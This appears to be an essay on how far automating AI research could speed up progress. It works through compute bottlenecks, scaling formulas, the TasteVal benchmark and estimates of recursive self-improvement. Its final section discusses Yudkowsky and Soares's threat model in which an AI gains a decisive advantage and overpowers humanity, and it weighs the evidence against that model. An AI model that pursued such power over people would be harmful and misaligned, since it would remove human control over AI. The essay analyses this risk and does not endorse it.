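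Greater diversity would also make it harder for copies to share what they learn directly, because averaging weight changes works best when the copies are nearly identical. Genewein and colleagues imagine two kinds of AI society, one made of very similar members that constantly pool their knowledge and one made of diverse specialists that compete as in a market. Low-rank updates might allow a compromise in which copies pool general knowledge through their shared weights and keep some differences in their own small additions to those weights. Their deepest biases would probably be in the shared weights, though.

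## What speed, numbers and the other advantages are worth in AI research

If AI systems did all the research at an AI company, they could outnumber its present staff and think many times faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies to estimate how much this would speed up progress. All three use the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but they differ in staff, talent and time. The last row of the table follows from the others.

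| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | What a leading company could hire if it grew quickly | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

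NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over the research. AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so their 50 years of work take only one calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three of that speedup. To these researchers, the company's 10 million chips seem to run 50 times slower, as if there were only 200,000.

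SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and nobody better than the median. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. On that guess, losing so much labour would slow progress at least tenfold, even with the same computing power. AutomatedCorp's labour advantage over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so Greenblatt and Lifland argue that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

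Under this argument, people who expect a chip shortage to make extra researchers nearly useless must either explain why having fewer researchers would do so much harm or claim that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

### Why gains may be smaller than losses

One explanation is that research labor is like water on a wheat field, where a hundred times less greatly reduces the yield but a hundred times more hardly helps. Today's companies may already have about as many researchers as their chips can keep busy. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this, because the computing power used in AI research has grown about ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and research kept benefiting throughout. They also imagine aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly, and to whom an ordinary human laboratory would look like AutomatedCorp. It would be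 a coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping right at human speed.

A commenter on the essay raised the better objection that SlowCorp's staff would struggle partly because AI companies developed their methods for a different balance of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per person and only a week, which is less time than a normal large training run takes. If it had always worked under these conditions, it would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. The argument is therefore much weaker, because it relies on the feeling that SlowCorp would obviously do badly.

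This objection doesn't apply to the alien example, which doesn't depend on putting a company in the wrong conditions. The example makes a large speed-up plausible, but it doesn't show whether to expect five times or fifty.

### A hundred researchers or one fast one

Models of research commonly combine speed and numbers in one formula. If *n* researchers each work at *s* times human speed, their progress in a year is proportional to

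*s* × *n*<sup>λ</sup>

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the work divides. Speed has no exponent because a team in which everything happens twice as fast does two years' work in one. Twice as many people usually achieve less than twice as much, because some repeat each other's work and others have to wait for a colleague's result.

The table gives progress as a multiple of what one researcher achieves at normal speed.

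| λ | 100 researchers | 10,000 researchers | One researcher, 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

If λ is 0.4, it takes 100,000 researchers to match one who works a hundred times faster. If λ is 0.75, the value used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it takes fewer than 500. A participant in the discussion of the slow corporations said 0.4 was about the harshest value they had heard of. Taken literally, a λ of 0.4 means that one person thinking 16 times faster could replace a laboratory of 1,000, which is hard to believe.

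λ may fall as a group grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would do the most divisible tasks first, so each further addition would help less. Greenblatt and Lifland's figures also allow for this, corresponding to a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees but 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. At 0.3, AutomatedCorp's 50-fold larger staff counts for only 3.2 times as much labour.

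With its 50-fold speed, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp, before counting its better staff. Greenblatt expects only 20 times the progress, so his guess already includes a large discount for the fixed supply of chips. He based the guess on intuition rather than measurement.

### Waiting for experiments

The formula overstates the value of speed when part of the work can't go faster. Suppose a project takes 60 days of thinking and programming and 40 days of waiting for experiments. Researchers who think 50 times faster finish their own part in 1.2 days, but the project still takes 41.2 days, which is only about 2.4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking could never make the project more than 2.5 times as fast, because the 40 days of waiting would remain.

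Running more experiments at the same time doesn't fully solve this. Researchers who start 50 experiments together can't use the results of one to design another. Each experiment also contains calculations that must happen in order, and Trammell notes that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten the time these take.

Fast thinkers could instead run smaller experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that by the time AI does all the research, better algorithms will let AutomatedCorp train a model about as good as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s. Training runs that small would allow a great many trials. But many published ideas that worked in small models didn't help large ones, or even made them worse. Researchers could hardly have learned how to train a model to reason by experimenting on GPT-2, because it was too weak to learn to reason.

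### Choosing better experiments

The formula has no terms for memory, knowledge or sensing, but they could change its existing terms. A model that has learned the literature may need fewer experiments because it can guess which ones will fail. One that can find every earlier result wastes less time repeating them. Lasting memory would let a model apply lessons from one project to the next. If copies shared those lessons, fewer of them would duplicate each other's work, which would raise λ. Sensing probably matters least here, since AI experiments already produce results as numbers, but a model could follow thousands of measurements during a training run and stop the run early if it was going badly.

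*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that measures the value of making better research choices. It gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, wrote the programs and ran them on a single H100 chip. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever came first.

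Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Because there were only eight problems, the true value could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

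In the 100-day project, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the waiting from 40 days to 17.4. Without faster thinking, the project would finish in 77.4 days, 1.3 times as fast as before. If thinking were also 50 times faster, it would finish in 18.6 days, 5.4 times as fast. The two advantages are worth more together than separately because each shortens the part of the project that limits the benefit of the other.

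The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, regardless of how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both rates are possible if an expert's score hardly rises in the last 20 hours. A slightly better model will then pass that score in half the time, so a small improvement in the result will count as a multiplier of 2. The three-month figure is therefore weak evidence that models are making much deeper discoveries.

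The problems in the test also had quick feedback and clear scores, and everyone was told which one to solve. In real research, someone has to decide which problem is worth solving, and may not find out for months whether the choice was right.

### When ideas get harder to find

Faster research doesn't by itself mean ever-accelerating progress, because easy discoveries tend to come first. Economists represent this with a formula based on work by Charles Jones in 1995:

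growth rate of *A* = α × *S*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

For AI, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *S* is the amount of research labour, and α is a constant. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. If *S* stays the same, growth slows as *A* rises, so human organisations have had to keep adding researchers to sustain it.

With full automation, however, a company with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers if its algorithms become twice as efficient. *S* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>. The growth rate therefore increases with *A* if λ is larger than β, the condition given in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

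Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of *A* then takes 84% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, all the later ones together take less than three more years, and *A* becomes infinite in the formula. That can't happen in reality, but progress could become very fast before some other limit stopped it. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last and the acceleration dies out.

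The number of researchers and the ability of each one affect this loop differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to population growth, because they let more AI researchers run on the same chips. Gains in capability raise the limit on what those researchers can do without adding to their number. In the paper's model, capability gains alone can't sustain exponential growth because the population stays fixed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually determine the pace.

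### More researchers than the work can use

The formula also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell argued in July 2026 that this can't be right, because two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery between them, whereas two factories that make the same robot have produced two robots.

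He imagines an attempt to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulation of the production line would let engineers test many improvements at once, but someone would have to develop the simulation first.

Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. They include anything that helps people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software for managing teams of agents. At any moment, useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. If AutomatedCorp's tools allowed it to use only 10,000 researchers productively, the other 190,000 would add nothing until the tools improved.

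What happens after AI takes over the research then depends on how fast the tools improve. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

| How fast the ability to divide research improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research labour | The usual model holds, and progress explodes if that model says it will |
| Faster than the technology being developed, but more slowly than the supply of labour | Progress still explodes, but later |
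| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why economists left out the other limit. It also means that past data are little help in finding where that limit lies. He expects a large one-time gain because copies of a model can easily share their work. But if the number of AI researchers keeps growing, it will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

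To find that limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small model more cheaply, for a fixed time. The tests in which 100 agents did worse as one team than as ten teams of ten were similar, though those agents used a fairly small model and had few tools for working together. The results show that such a limit can appear with a modest number of agents, but it may not stay that low.

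Speed avoids much of the problem of coordinating a larger group. A group that thinks 50 times faster doesn't need to add members or exchange more messages, so it can use its advantage without better tools for dividing the work, but it still has to wait for experiments.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

How much that wait matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by examining how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024.

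They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when prices change. If computing power gets 1% cheaper compared with wages, the amount a company uses per employee rises by σ%. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. When it is 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

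Whitfill and Wu used two models and got opposite results. In one, σ was 2.58, so extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, it was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more chips.

The models give different estimates because they count different things. The model that gave 2.58 counts computing power. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that they spent a larger share of their money on it. If they had needed people and chips in fixed proportions, that share would have fallen.

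The other model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger, such an experiment costs ten times as much. In the data, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests they couldn't replace experiments with more staff.

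The data, which cover only four companies and 27 company-years, can't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption itself makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate near zero could therefore be badly wrong. A later estimate, which may define training differently, is that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. The ratio of research to training computing power matters less than whether it changed over time, which nobody outside the companies knows.

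Even a moderate shortage would matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an economist's formula in which chips and labour are only weak substitutes (σ is about 0.83). With the chips fixed, unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. If *L* is labour as a multiple of today's amount and both inputs have equal weight, the speed-up is

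(½ + ½ × *L*<sup>−0.2</sup>)<sup>−5</sup>

As *L* grows without limit, this approaches 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. AutomatedCorp has 160 times as much labour, which gives about 7, compared with Greenblatt's 20. Reaching 20 would take more than 100,000 times as much labour. So someone who accepts this formula can agree with Greenblatt that automation would greatly speed up research but reject his estimate.

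AI researchers might get around the shortage by holding the size of their largest model fixed. As algorithms improved, each experiment would need less computing power, so the same chips could run more of them. According to a reply in the discussion of the slow corporations, AutomatedCorp might have to use training runs a thousand times smaller, which would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it would make that up in a few months, as long as what it learned still worked at the smaller scale.

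### How strong the feedback is now

AI already helps with AI research, so it may be possible to measure the loop directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress could keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

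They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. For progress to keep the same pace with no more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

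Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points make research only about 1.9 times as productive, so the acceleration would die out if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They find that the gain has been increasing recently, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 9% comes from what companies and their employees report, and most of the other available figures come from them too.

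| Measure | Change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of technical workers, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers' own estimates |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times | Self-reported, in Anthropic's report on the model |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing power spent running coding models, over six months | 100 times | OpenAI |
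| Progress per hour of experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 against experts | 2.3 times | Test by Jaffe and Sherburn |

These figures measure different things. Merged code can rise eightfold while discoveries rise much less, just as far more code led to only somewhat more releases at ordinary software companies. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses its models, not what it gains from them. A worker's estimate of their own speed is also not a measurement of it. Jaffe and Sherburn's result doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, but it covers only one part of research.

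The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement a year but cite other estimates of up to tenfold. If the tenfold estimate were right and research effort had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The estimated 9% would exceed that, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, the threshold would rise again. The estimates are too rough to show whether the loop is self-sustaining. The companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

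Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on the same process adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and expect them especially in work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster. AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at the work most people do.

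Money could strengthen the loop, since better AI earns more, which pays for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and the result depends on automation continuing to spread fast enough to overcome bottlenecks.

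### A lead on one or two dimensions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that AI could overpower humanity without surpassing it in every ability. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated larger societies with better technology and planning, though their brains were no different. It adds that small advantages can compound very quickly.

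Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the gap between transistors and neurons that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if it took a thousand transistor switches in sequence to do the work of one neural signal. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, and it leaves out the computation a neuron needs to decide whether to fire. Today's language models don't work this way and are nowhere near that fast. Judging by the research models, though, the exact figure seems to matter little for many projects. In the 100-day project, thinking 10,000 times faster saves only about one day more than thinking 50 times faster.

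That is evidence against speed alone being decisive when the work has to wait for something. It is much weaker evidence about activities with little waiting, such as mathematics, breaking into computer systems or planning against an opponent who has to think in real time. The 100-day project also supports the "or two" in their claim, because speed and better choice of experiments helped far more together than either did alone.

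The conquistadors are weaker evidence, because a lead in technology and planning wasn't their only advantage. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside the Spanish. Whether small leads compound depends on how strong the feedback loop is. If Cunningham and colleagues' estimates are right and stay constant, a laboratory that puts 10% more effort into research than its rival would eventually have algorithms about 26% more efficient, and its lead would then stop growing. If the feedback were above the threshold, the lead would keep widening.

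Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower effects. As Genewein and colleagues summarise their view, AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. Some economic research also suggests gradual change. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks. Growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still do limit overall output. They call their figures very preliminary.

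Faster research might also change the economy less than researchers expect. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that private research and development accounts for about 10% of productivity growth, while giving workers more equipment accounts for about 50%. Companies would still have to build and install the equipment that new discoveries make possible.

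This is good evidence against an overnight change in how most people work, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's concern, which is whether one party could overpower the others. That doesn't require the whole economy to change first. An AI company can use its own model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or builders to adopt it. The evidence from AI research supports a large speed-up in that field, though there is disagreement over whether it will be a few times or 20 times. A decisive advantage would also require two things that none of the growth models describes: that no rival had similar AI, and that the AI could turn its lead in research into power outside the laboratory before others caught up.
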